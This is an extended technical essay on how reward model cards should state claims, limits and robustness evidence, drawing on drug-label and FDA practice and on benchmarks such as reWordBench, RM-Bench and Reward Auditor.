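The entries on known failures are the weakest. On the 2024 card, NVIDIA warns that the model may produce "socially unacceptable or undesirable text", but the model outputs only a single number. The warning evidently comes from a template for chatbots, as does the performance metrics entry, which lists "Throughput and Latency", both measures of speed. NVIDIA advertises a "leaderboard topping" reward model on the page but gives no accuracy score there.

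Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM* card is for a reward model, but its limitations section warns of problematic outputs from models with limited safety training, and its performance table lists chatbots' results on tests such as school mathematics. Ai2's newer card has only a link to general guidelines on responsible use and a note that the Tülu 3 models are for research and education.

A suitable warning can be short. In *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, NVIDIA states that it trained the model on English preference data and has not tested it on other languages, and that the scores may be biased or incorrect. The warning about scores applies to any reward model, but the statement about languages serves the same purpose as the standard sentence about children on a drug label. It is more informative than the 2024 card's line that the model "may not work" for other languages, which could mean either that NVIDIA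 saw the model fail or that it never tested it.

Process reward models need extra instructions because the user has to divide a solution into steps before the model can score them. The card for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recommends separating steps with blank lines and explains that each step gets a score between 0 and 1. *VRPRM*, whose model scores reasoning about images, lists best-of-N selection among four research uses. It also clearly excludes use as a standalone assistant, though few people would have tried that.

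The most candid description of a model's faults comes from a personal account. In *npc fin prm 7b*, Bachu describes a 2026 process reward model for financial reasoning. The scores rank solutions well, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on 200 validation examples, but Bachu warns that they make poor probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.21. A user who reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right will typically be off by about 21 percentage points. Three of the four qualities that the model scores separately rise and fall almost together, so they amount to little more than one. Outside finance, the model wrongly flagged 5.2% of correct mathematical solutions.

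With only 200 examples, these figures are rough, and Bachu ran the tests personally. Users can still learn more from them about how the model fails than from any of the six cards in the table.

### Counts across many models

Wider counts suggest that these gaps are typical of AI documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing open models, as they stood in October 2022. Software searched each card for keywords marking the standard sections.

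| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers wrote much more about how they had built a model than about how well it worked. More than half of the models on the platform had no card, although those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. These figures are four years old and cover every kind of model, so they can't show how today's reward models are documented. Some reward models still appear without a card. In *Add model card for gPRM-qwen*, for example, Hugging Face staff member nielsr offered to add a card that linked to the paper and the code.

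The limitations section of a model card may not describe any of the model's limitations. Liang and colleagues found that 89.2% of the limitations sections among the top 100 cards contained disclaimers, such as saying the model is not for production. Only about 27% of all limitations sections discussed the model's limits.

A more recent figure comes from EvalEval, a research coalition that collects published results for AI models and records which details of each test the developer disclosed. Its undated guide, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, reports that only about 3% of scores are documented fully enough for a reader to rerun the test with the same prompts, settings, random seeds and version of the testing software. Rerunning a test on a scalar reward model requires fewer of these details than on a chatbot, because a scalar reward model doesn't generate text at random. But the remaining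 details still matter, since Skywork's two RM-Bench figures for one scalar model differ by 7.4 points.

EvalEval treats a missing detail as a claim the developer chose not to make, which is a fair rule for reading a card. If NVIDIA gives no score for a model, it has not claimed any particular accuracy, and users shouldn't assume one from the company's reputation or that of an earlier version.

### AI labels in US health regulation

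The FDA has drafted a label for medical AI that covers much of what reward model cards omit. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is for companies whose medical devices use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. An appendix contains a sample model card with entries for intended use, performance, and limitations, including known biases and ways the model can fail. The FDA also asks for confidence intervals and separate results for relevant groups of patients.

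The FDA doesn't require companies to use this format. The guidance was still a draft at the end of 2025, and FDA guidance isn't binding even when final. The device's card would also be more credible than a reward model's, because the FDA reviews many such devices, and the studies behind them, before they are sold.

A second US label, which did have legal force, covered software often included in hospitals' record systems that predicts, for example, which patients will develop sepsis. From January 2025, a 2024 rule from the federal office that certifies health software required developers who supply such predictive tools with certified products to describe 31 "source attributes" in plain language. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, and its accuracy on data from the original source and on data from elsewhere. If nobody has tested the tool on outside data, the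 software must show the user that this information is missing.

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, the same office proposed removing it as part of a deregulation package. Anyone citing either label as a current requirement should check what the two agencies have decided since. Both labels remain useful as lists of questions whatever their legal status, and the treatment of missing outside tests would suit reward models particularly well.

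A good format alone doesn't make a label believable. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners sample labels for image-recognition models, modelled on the energy labels for household appliances. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The practitioners' trust depended heavily on the issuer's credibility, and they disagreed about whether developers should certify their own models. Similar concerns led Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, to propose cards that outside auditors could check under European rules. They added separate cards for the use case and for the model's operation after release, since an auditor can't judge a model without knowing what it is for.

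### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A developer might object that reward model cards should not be measured against drug labels. There are at least five reasons for this objection, some better than others.

Anyone can rerun a test on a reward model with open weights, whereas patients can't repeat a clinical trial. For example, a user can download Skywork's model and run RM-Bench on it the same day. This seems to me the best argument against requiring approval before release, since users can find errors in a published score without a regulator.

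Users need the set-up to rerun a developer's tests, and developers rarely document it in full. Users also can't tell from the weights how many other versions the developer trained and discarded, or whether the training data overlapped with the test. A startup can check pairwise accuracy in an afternoon, but to see what happens over weeks of reinforcement learning, it has to pay for the training. Skywork's model had about 51,000 downloads in one month. Even if those came from only a few hundred separate teams, it would be wasteful for each to repeat a test that Skywork could run once. So open weights weaken the case for prior approval, but they make full disclosure of the set-up more valuable.

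NVIDIA replaced its 235B generative reward model after less than three months, while a large drug trial can take years. If developers took that long to collect evidence, their robustness claims would be out of date by the time they were published.

Most reward model tests are quick, and released weights don't change, so a claim about version 1.0 stays true of that version, provided the card gives the version and date. It is harder to know whether the claim holds for the next version. Adult drug trials can sometimes support use in children, but Ai2's repeated runs suggest caution about carrying a result over from one version of a reward model to the next. For pairwise accuracy, rerunning the test will usually be easier than arguing that the old result still applies. Users will also apply the reward model to policy models that didn't exist when the developer tested it, so the card should name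 the policy models used in the test.

The most serious objection to the comparison with drug labels is that reward models have no fixed population of patients. A depression trial samples from people with depression, so its confidence interval can inform estimates for other people with depression. Nobody can sample from "all prompts". The interval of 77% to 85% on JudgeBench applies to pairs like those in JudgeBench, which may be nothing like the text on a forum full of typos.

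A developer can partly answer this by defining a population, such as English mathematics questions of up to 8,000 tokens with responses from three named models, and sampling from it. Drug companies do much the same when they decide which patients to admit to a trial. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy model changes its responses according to the scores it receives. The closest medical parallel is an antibiotic, which can stop working because its use favours resistant bacteria. A sample of ordinary responses can't establish how a reward model will perform as the policy adapts to it, so the claim has to specify the policy model, the training method and the amount of training. As with drugs, the evidence must match the conditions of use, but a reward model user can learn less from an average over a test set than a doctor can from an average over patients.

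**Many developers are small.** A drug company can hope to recover the cost of its trials from sales, but someone who gives a model away can't, and might stop releasing models if doing so required a programme of controlled experiments.

Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models, and each took about 40 minutes. Bachu's card shows that one person can report faults that large companies leave out. Testing takes more work than writing a card, but how much is required can depend on what the developer claims, as it does for drugs. A student who releases a reward model should have to run a reinforcement learning experiment if they call the model robust under reinforcement learning, but not if they write "not tested for reinforcement learning" on the card.

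Under this answer, developers who face a burden only when they make a claim may disclose less, and users would lose even the imperfect scores they have now. NVIDIA's 2026 cards may be an example, but the company has not explained the omission. To avoid this, readers would have to treat silence as a gap, as EvalEval does, rather than as modesty.

Unlike a bad drug, a bad reward model harms people indirectly, by producing a worse policy model. The policy model's developer can still test it before anyone uses it, which is a good reason to ask for less evidence than the FDA does, especially when the reward model only helps choose among a few responses that a person will read.

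The later test catches only the problems its designers think to look for. OpenAI needed months to trace its goblins, even though they were conspicuous and harmless, and a slight preference for stereotyped job advice would be much harder to notice. Indirect harm is also harder to report. A doctor who sees a rash knows which drugs the patient took, but someone who receives bad advice from a chatbot doesn't know which reward model its developer used. The evidence required should therefore depend on what could go wrong in the stated use, with a smaller acceptable loss where mistakes are serious or hard to detect.

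The extra stage also makes better evidence available. Benchmark accuracy is a surrogate for the quality of the responses produced by training on the reward model or selected with it. Reward model developers can check that link more easily than drug companies can check theirs, because they don't have to wait years to see whether patients survive.

Requiring two trials by default, a fixed significance level and approval before release is hard to justify for reward models. The drug rules on warnings are much easier to adopt, and none of the five objections applies to them. A developer who has seen a plausible failure can report it without a controlled study, and one who hasn't tested a use can say so without further work.

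The example release's card names three intended uses but has nothing useful for any other row of the table above. Its developer could improve the card without running any tests by stating the length of the longest text in the training pairs, the languages they cover, and that nobody has tested the model as a target for reinforcement learning. The startup planning weeks of training would then know that it would be the first to test the model this way.

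## How to state a claim and the conditions under which it holds

No test result could contradict the word "robust" on the example release's card. If someone shows that the reward model misjudges misspelled text, the developer can reply that the word referred to paraphrases. A claim that can turn out false needs six parts:

> For *this use*, on *these prompts and responses*, *this change* lowers *this measure* by less than *this margin*, with *this much confidence*.

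Suppose the developer has tested the example release only on reworded text. The card could then make this invented claim:

> Rewording that keeps the meaning lowers the pairwise accuracy of version 1.0 by less than 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This claim applies to choosing the best of up to 16 responses to English questions about school mathematics and general knowledge, where the responses come from three named policy models and are at most 2,000 tokens long.

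The sentence is clumsy, but the forum team, the legal team and the startup can each see that the developer has claimed nothing about their use.

### Choosing the six parts

The card lists three uses, but the claim covers only best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy is a reasonable guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-16 selection, but a poor guide to how well it works for reinforcement learning. Data filtering needs a different measure because it compares responses to different prompts.

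The prompts and responses define the population from which the developer drew the test pairs. The description of the change needs a link to the exact procedure, since a person and a language model can reword the same text quite differently. In a claim about optimisation, the change would be an amount of training against the reward model.

A robustness claim can rest on measures other than accuracy. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on translated preference pairs and also checked how often each model gave the same verdict as in English. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama's verdicts changed less between languages. A developer who claims stable verdicts should therefore measure how often verdicts change. The card should also give the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for pairs but 25% on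 most of RewardBench 2, where the reward model picks one correct response out of four.

The margin and the confidence level determine what counts as success.

| Measured loss (invented) | 95% confidence interval | Claim of "less than 3 points" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.8 to 2.2 | Supported |
| 2.5 points | 1.0 to 4.0 | Undecided |
| 5.0 points | 3.8 to 6.2 | False |

In the second case the developer can't publish the claim, even though the measured loss is below 3 points. Raising the margin to 5 points after seeing the result would allow the developer to publish it, but would also make the claim worthless. The developer should write the claim and choose the margin and sample size before running the test, as drug companies do with their primary endpoints.

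### What "valid" means in measurement

A precise claim can still rest on a test that measures the wrong thing. Psychologists have long had this problem because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask whether a measurement has construct validity, meaning that it accurately reflects what they want to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the term to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and applies it to language models, where a benchmark score matters only as an estimate of an underlying capability.

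*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence. Content validity is how much of a concept a test covers. A paraphrase test, for example, covers only part of what "robust" can mean. Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an outside result, such as the quality of the responses a reward model selects. The third kind compares measures with each other, so a safety score should agree with other measures of safety and should not correlate with unrelated ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats such evidence as one cumulative argument and warns against using the kinds as a checklist. For a reward model, that argument has to support a particular use of the score.

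Research on AI benchmarks has adopted these ideas only recently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, and proposed eight recommendations and a checklist. Only 16% of the articles it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies.

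An informal audit of ArmoRM shows how much a verdict can depend on the test data. ArmoRM is a reward model that combines 19 outputs, called heads, into one score. Each head is labelled with a quality such as safety, helpfulness or verbosity. The audit checked how often each head gave a higher score to the response people preferred, and passed a head if it did so reliably on at least 65% of pairs.

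| Test data | Heads that passed, of 19 |
|---|---|
| 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, ordinary human preferences | 1 |
| RewardBench, pairs built around specific skills | 17 |
| HelpSteer2, pairs differing in overall rating | 18 |

The results in the first row are better than they look. At least three of the failed heads were right on 57% to 61% of pairs, which is clearly better than chance with 800 pairs. The first test also measured agreement with human preferences, which a good verbosity head need not predict if people don't prefer longer answers. The verbosity head agreed with those preferences on only 39% of the hh-rlhf pairs, but it measures verbosity well: it picked the wordier response 95% of the time on pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity.

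The audit also found a problem that better test data did not remove. On 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the safety head picked the more helpful response 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness head. That difference could easily be chance, but a head that measured only safety should have been close to 50%. A developer could truthfully report that the safety head is 95% accurate on one set of refusals, and a user who assumed from its name that it measures only safety would still be misled.

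### The limits a card should state

Each limit below can change a result enough to mislead a user. The entries for the example release are invented.

| Limit | Entry for the example release |
|---|---|
| Language | English |
| Domain | School mathematics and general knowledge, with a score for each |
| Length | Up to 2,000 tokens per response |
| Chat format | The base model's standard format, no system prompt |
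| Policy models | Three, with names and versions |
| Use | Best-of-N up to 16; reinforcement learning and filtering not tested |
| Comparison across prompts | Not tested |

Domain matters because an average can hide a weak subject. RewardBench 2 has six domains, and Malik and colleagues report a score for each.

| | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ai2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 74.3 |
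| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.6 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4 | 80.5 | 90.7 |
| Ties (several right answers) | 81.2 | 81.1 | 76.4 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 72.8 |

Skywork's model has the best average of the three but is 12 points behind Gemini in mathematics. Its scores range from 98.4 for focus (staying on topic) to 66.3 for precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"). The average weights each domain equally, although precise instructions has 160 prompts and focus has 495. If every prompt counted equally, Skywork's average would rise from 84.1 to about 88.7. Either method is acceptable, but a card that gives only the average should state which one was used.

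Domain scores can likewise hide differences within a domain. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that INF-ORM-70B scored 70% overall on a set of ethics questions. That figure combined 98% on questions about virtues with 42% on questions about which situation is more pleasant, where guessing would earn 50%. Opposing biases can also cancel out in an average. Leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured them for gender and profession, so an overall bias score near zero did not mean that they were neutral.

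#### Language

Most reward model tests are in English. Gureja and colleagues machine-translated RewardBench into 23 languages, had people check the translations, and tested 25 reward models. On average, generative reward models scored about 3 points lower than in English, and scalar ones more than 8 points lower. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a scalar model, scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Some of the drop may come from the translations, because reward models scored higher when the translation was better. A developer who calls a reward model "multilingual" based on its average over 23 languages would lead Hebrew speakers to expect a much better model than they get.

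Newer models have nearly closed this gap on the same test. In *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual generative model from NVIDIA scored 89.6% in English and 89.0% across the 23 languages. But it scored 76.3% on MM-Eval, a different test covering 18 languages. The questions differ, so language may not explain the whole drop. The card should therefore name the test as well as the languages.

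#### Length, chat format and policy models

A model card can report accuracy at different context lengths as well as a maximum length. *LongRM* (2025) introduces a benchmark that reports accuracy separately for each range of context lengths, which is a convenient format for a card.

Chat format covers the markers that separate the user's turn from the response, any system prompt, and how a task is divided into a prompt and a response. A wrong format is easy to overlook because the scores still look ordinary. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first used the same fixed question as the prompt for every item in one set of moral judgements and had the reward model score the item as the response. INF-ORM-70B was right on 39% of the properly matched pairs in this format, and on 99.6% when the prompt contained an instruction. The researchers conclude that their low scores reflected the format and should not count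 as evidence of poor ethical judgement. A user who unknowingly adopted the first format would get below-chance accuracy on this task.

The entry for policy models should include their model families, because a match with the reward model's own family matters in reinforcement learning.

### Comparing scores across prompts

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be useless for filtering. Suppose it gives these invented scores:

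| Prompt | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100%, but a team that keeps every response scoring above 3.5 will keep a wrong answer about France and discard good legal advice. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this, because adding 3 to both scores in the second row would leave the training loss unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that if the training data never links two domains through similar comparisons, the data give no basis for comparing scores between them.

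Scores do contain some information about quality across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) had six open reward models score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30%. People had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The kept responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. NVIDIA's warning that scores do not translate across unrelated prompts is therefore a sensible default but too pessimistic for this dataset.

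When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski corrected scores by subtracting each prompt's typical score, the kept responses got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The correction had removed useful information about which prompts had better responses.

They also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without this information had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.118 points lower. A developer who used pairwise accuracy to choose a reward model for filtering would have picked the worse model. A claim about filtering should instead be based on the average quality of the responses the filter keeps.

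Fixed cut-offs need particular care because the share of responses they keep can change between datasets. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half. In a related dataset, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models.

A reward model's scores can depend on the language of the text. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored the same content in 23 languages and found that reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. With a single cut-off on safety data, an older Skywork model accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although its pairwise accuracy was high in both (93% and 87%). One bad response to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and was rejected, but scored 3.57 in Ukrainian and was accepted.

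Separate cut-offs for each language only partly solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, language-detection software labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The lower English cut-off then applied to them, and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%. A multilingual card should at least give the average score for the same content in each language.

### What else defines a generative reward model

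With a scalar reward model, the weights and the input format largely determine the score. With a generative reward model, the instructions matter as well. Many such models work from a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) writes the resulting reward as

r(x, y) = S(q(τ); R)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and R the rubric. The judge, a language model, produces a written assessment τ that ends in a verdict on each criterion. The verdicts become the scores q(τ), and the aggregation rule S combines them into one number. Changing the rubric, the judge or the rule changes the reward, even if the name on the model card stays the same.

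Changing the judge's prompt can shift which mistakes it makes. *CUARewardBench* (2025) had models judge whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5VL-32B's "success" verdicts were right 9.1 points more often, but its "failure" verdicts were right 4.4 points less often. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative model on RewardBench 2 and reported the better result, so a user who writes a third prompt can't assume the published score still applies. The language of the instructions also matters. Anugraha and colleagues got their best results with instructions and reasoning in English, even when the text under review was in another language.

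How rubric criteria are combined into a score can affect training results. A developer can have the judge mark each criterion and add up the marks, or use implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score (*Judging the Judges*, 2026). In a control experiment with 8-billion-parameter models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with implicit aggregation led to a final score of 47.6, compared with 29.5 for the standard rubric reward.

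*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 when a response cites a source and 0.05 when it doesn't, but only 0.6 for a polite tone and 0.4 for a rude one. If both weights are 1, citing a source adds 0.9 to the total and politeness adds 0.2, so a policy model trained on this reward receives much more for citations. The card should therefore state both the weights and how the judge's answers become numbers.

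A robustness claim should also name the judge, because the measured result can depend on it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges graded the same trained models against physicians' criteria. Training lowered the models' scores by 8.2 points under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, and by 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Good records of these settings can be brief. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) names Qwen3-8B as the judge for training and Qwen3-32B for the final evaluation, and states that each request contains at most four rubric items. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the exact revision of the weights for every open model. For two judges they could reach only through a provider, they give the model identifiers, the date of the queries and the number of repeated ratings per response. The date matters because users can't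 keep a copy of a hosted model.

### What belongs in the summary

A fair objection to all this is that few people will read it. A user comparing ten reward models may spend a minute on each card and miss a warning in the twentieth row of a table. US drug labels address this problem by opening with a short section of highlights before the full text.

The best candidates for a summary are limits that users could easily cross without noticing. An input that exceeds the maximum length may produce an error message, so that limit can go further down. A bad cut-off produces no error message and leaves the user with a poor dataset. Any listed use that the developer hasn't tested also belongs at the top, since readers will otherwise assume that "intended" means "tested". For the example release, an invented summary could read:

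> This reward model was tested for choosing among up to 16 English responses about school mathematics and general knowledge. Rewording lowers accuracy by less than 3 points (95% confidence). Accuracy is 88% on general knowledge but 71% on mathematics. The model was not tested for reinforcement learning or data filtering, and one cut-off score should not be applied to different prompts when filtering data. System prompts should be left out.

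The developer doesn't need to list every language and subject that the tests left out, as long as readers treat anything the documentation doesn't mention as a gap in the evidence, as EvalEval does. The legal team can then rule out the example release after reading one sentence.

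## How to test whether scores survive changes in wording and format

Before claiming that rewording costs less than 3 points of accuracy, a developer has to measure the loss. The test starts with preference pairs whose better response is already known and has four steps:

1. Choose changes in wording or format that should leave the better response better.
2. Check that they do.
3. Score every pair before and after the change.
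4. Compare the two verdicts on each pair and work out how large the loss could be.

Scoring is routine. It is easier to make mistakes when choosing the changes, checking them and comparing the scores, and published tests contain mistakes to learn from.

### Choosing the changes

Wu and colleagues collected 28 changes in reWordBench, which applies them to pairs from the first RewardBench.

| Group | Examples |
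|---|---|
| Templates | Ten quotation marks on each side; spaces around punctuation; a random web address at the end; a prompt in a letter-shift cipher |
| Natural noise | Paraphrases; translation into Spanish and back; typos; a missing word; letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets |
| Changes for one subject | Shorter variable names in code; a different format for the final answer in mathematics |

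Templates are the safest way to change a prompt without changing its meaning, but they can produce prompts that few users would write, such as text in cipher. Natural noise is closer to what users send but more likely to change the meaning by accident. Developers should choose tests based on the reward model's stated use. A model that filters forum posts needs a test with typos, while changes to bullet points and bold type matter more for a model that chooses among chatbot responses.

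Paraphrases also vary widely in how much they change. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that take images as well as text. On one measure of inconsistency (lower is better), GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 when only words changed, 0.204 when the sentence structure changed, and 0.300 when the instruction switched between describing an action and describing its goal. Two dedicated reward models stayed below 0.12 even on the last kind of change. A card that reports a paraphrase test should therefore include a few of the paraphrases, so readers can see how large the changes were.

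### Checking that the right answer survived

For changes such as back-translation, Wu and colleagues kept a new version only if software rated it at least 0.7 for similarity to the original. They also checked a small number of changed texts by hand. Errors can still get through. In one of their own examples, conversion to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark", the better response in a pair about ocean animals, into "Dolphin in Shark". A lower score for the changed version is justified.

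In one example from Reward Auditor, the test by Zang and colleagues, the edit turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The question is which weekday the 23rd falls on in a month that starts on a Monday. The original response correctly answers Tuesday. The "length extension" version, which should only add detail, counts 23 days forward from the 1st instead of 22 and answers Wednesday. A good reward model's confidence should drop here, but the test would record the drop as a weakness.

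Such errors can use up the whole margin. Suppose people check 200 changed pairs and find that in 6 of them the "better" response is no longer better. A perfect reward model would then show a loss of about 3 points. The developer should have people judge a random sample of changed pairs without seeing the original labels, and publish how often they agree with those labels. For code and mathematics, software can check the pairs by running the program or comparing the final answer. The developer must remove bad pairs before the reward model scores anything, or they will be tempted to find fault mainly with the pairs the model got wrong.

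### Accuracy before and after: reWordBench

Wu and colleagues ran reWordBench on ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, seven scalar and three generative. The results for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, depended heavily on the type of change to the input.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% | 92% |
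| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Format of final answer in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt in cipher | 91% | 66% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% | 59% |

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell, so the reward model had apparently been relying partly on the box.

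The ranking also shifted. After 18 of the 28 changes, the scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the best. A user who expects messy input may well pick the wrong model by choosing the one at the top of the leaderboard.

A second experiment shows that a small loss isn't always a good sign. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the standard way and another with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

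| RewardBench category | Training | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points |
| Difficult chat | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 points |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 points |

On safety, the model trained with the penalty has a smaller drop in accuracy than the standard model, but it is less accurate both before and after the changes. A reward model that chose at random would show no drop, so the card should give both accuracies as well as the difference. The penalty otherwise worked well. It halved the drop on difficult chat and reduced drops under changes that were nothing like paraphrases. In best-of-64 selection and related training, a language model judge preferred the responses it produced over the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons.

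Some changes in wording or format left the rankings almost intact but shifted the scores a lot. These shifts matter little for best-of-N selection if all the responses have the same format, but they can greatly change which data passes a fixed cut-off. A claim about filtering should therefore be backed by the change in scores as well as the change in rankings.

Other developers can run the same test on their own models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) ran it on reward models built on Gemma and Qwen, comparing a new training method with two existing ones.

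### Style against substance: RM-Bench

reWordBench mostly changes both responses in the same way. In practice a wrong answer can also be the better-presented one, and RM-Bench tests for this. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly said "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

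The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote a good and a bad response, so a reward model can't pick the good one just by favoring the writing style of a stronger language model. People checked the facts in the chat responses, and software checked the code and mathematics. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists).

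Pairing each of the three good versions with each of the three bad ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. The good response is more elaborate in the three "easy" comparisons, and the bad response is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones.

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
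| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 reward models tested, but it did worse than guessing on hard comparisons, where the bad response looked better. On hard comparisons in mathematics, it was right only 28.4% of the time. Newer reward models, such as NVIDIA's 32B model, do much better on hard comparisons.

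SOLAR has the opposite bias. It tends to prefer plain responses, so it does best on the "hard" comparisons. Someone who read only that column would take it for the most robust of the three. A large gap between easy and hard in either direction is a warning sign, so a card should give all three figures.

RM-Bench accuracy may also help predict how well a policy model performs after training with a reward model. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policy models trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But with so few reward models, chance could explain even the higher correlation (p = 0.07).

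A developer who copies this design should recheck the shortened responses. In the chat section, GPT-4o cut the bad responses from an average of 406 tokens to 40, and a summary that short can leave out the mistake that made the response bad.

### Reward Auditor step by step

Accuracy changes only when a reward model changes which response it scores higher. Suppose a typo shrinks the gap between two scores from 1.5 to 0.4. The better response still scores higher, but by the Bradley–Terry formula the model's confidence in it falls from 82% to 60%. Zang and colleagues built Reward Auditor, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to detect such drops in confidence.

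The **confidence difference** for each pair is the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. In the example above, confidence falls by 22 points. It may rise for other pairs.

**Permutation test.** The average loss might be luck. If the change had no systematic effect, a loss of 22 points on a pair would have been just as likely as a gain of 22. Software therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the average relative to its standard error, and repeats this B times. If c of the repeats give a result at least as large as the real one, then

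p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 4 of 999 repeats at least as large as the real result, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, and for most of the reward models they often weren't.

With enough pairs, even a trivial loss produces a tiny p-value. The method therefore also computes an effect size, which is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the differences. An effect size of 0.5 means the average loss is half as large as the typical spread of differences across pairs.

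Testing several changes requires a correction for multiple tests. Zang and colleagues tested ten changes. Five affect the prompt: quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant link and typos. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, extra length, Markdown, translation, and translation with Markdown. Even if none of the ten did any harm, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

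The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. It finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Reward Auditor uses a variant with looser limits for groups of changes that appear to contain many real effects.

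Finally, the method classifies a reward model as unsuitable for a kind of input if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses.

#### What it found

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of 26 reward models failed on the chat section of RM-Bench, but their detailed results show significant losses for 22. Of these, 15 had significant losses under changes to the prompt as well as changes to the responses. Translation caused significant losses in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and spaces around punctuation in only 3. The models were much more robust in mathematics and code than in chat and safety.

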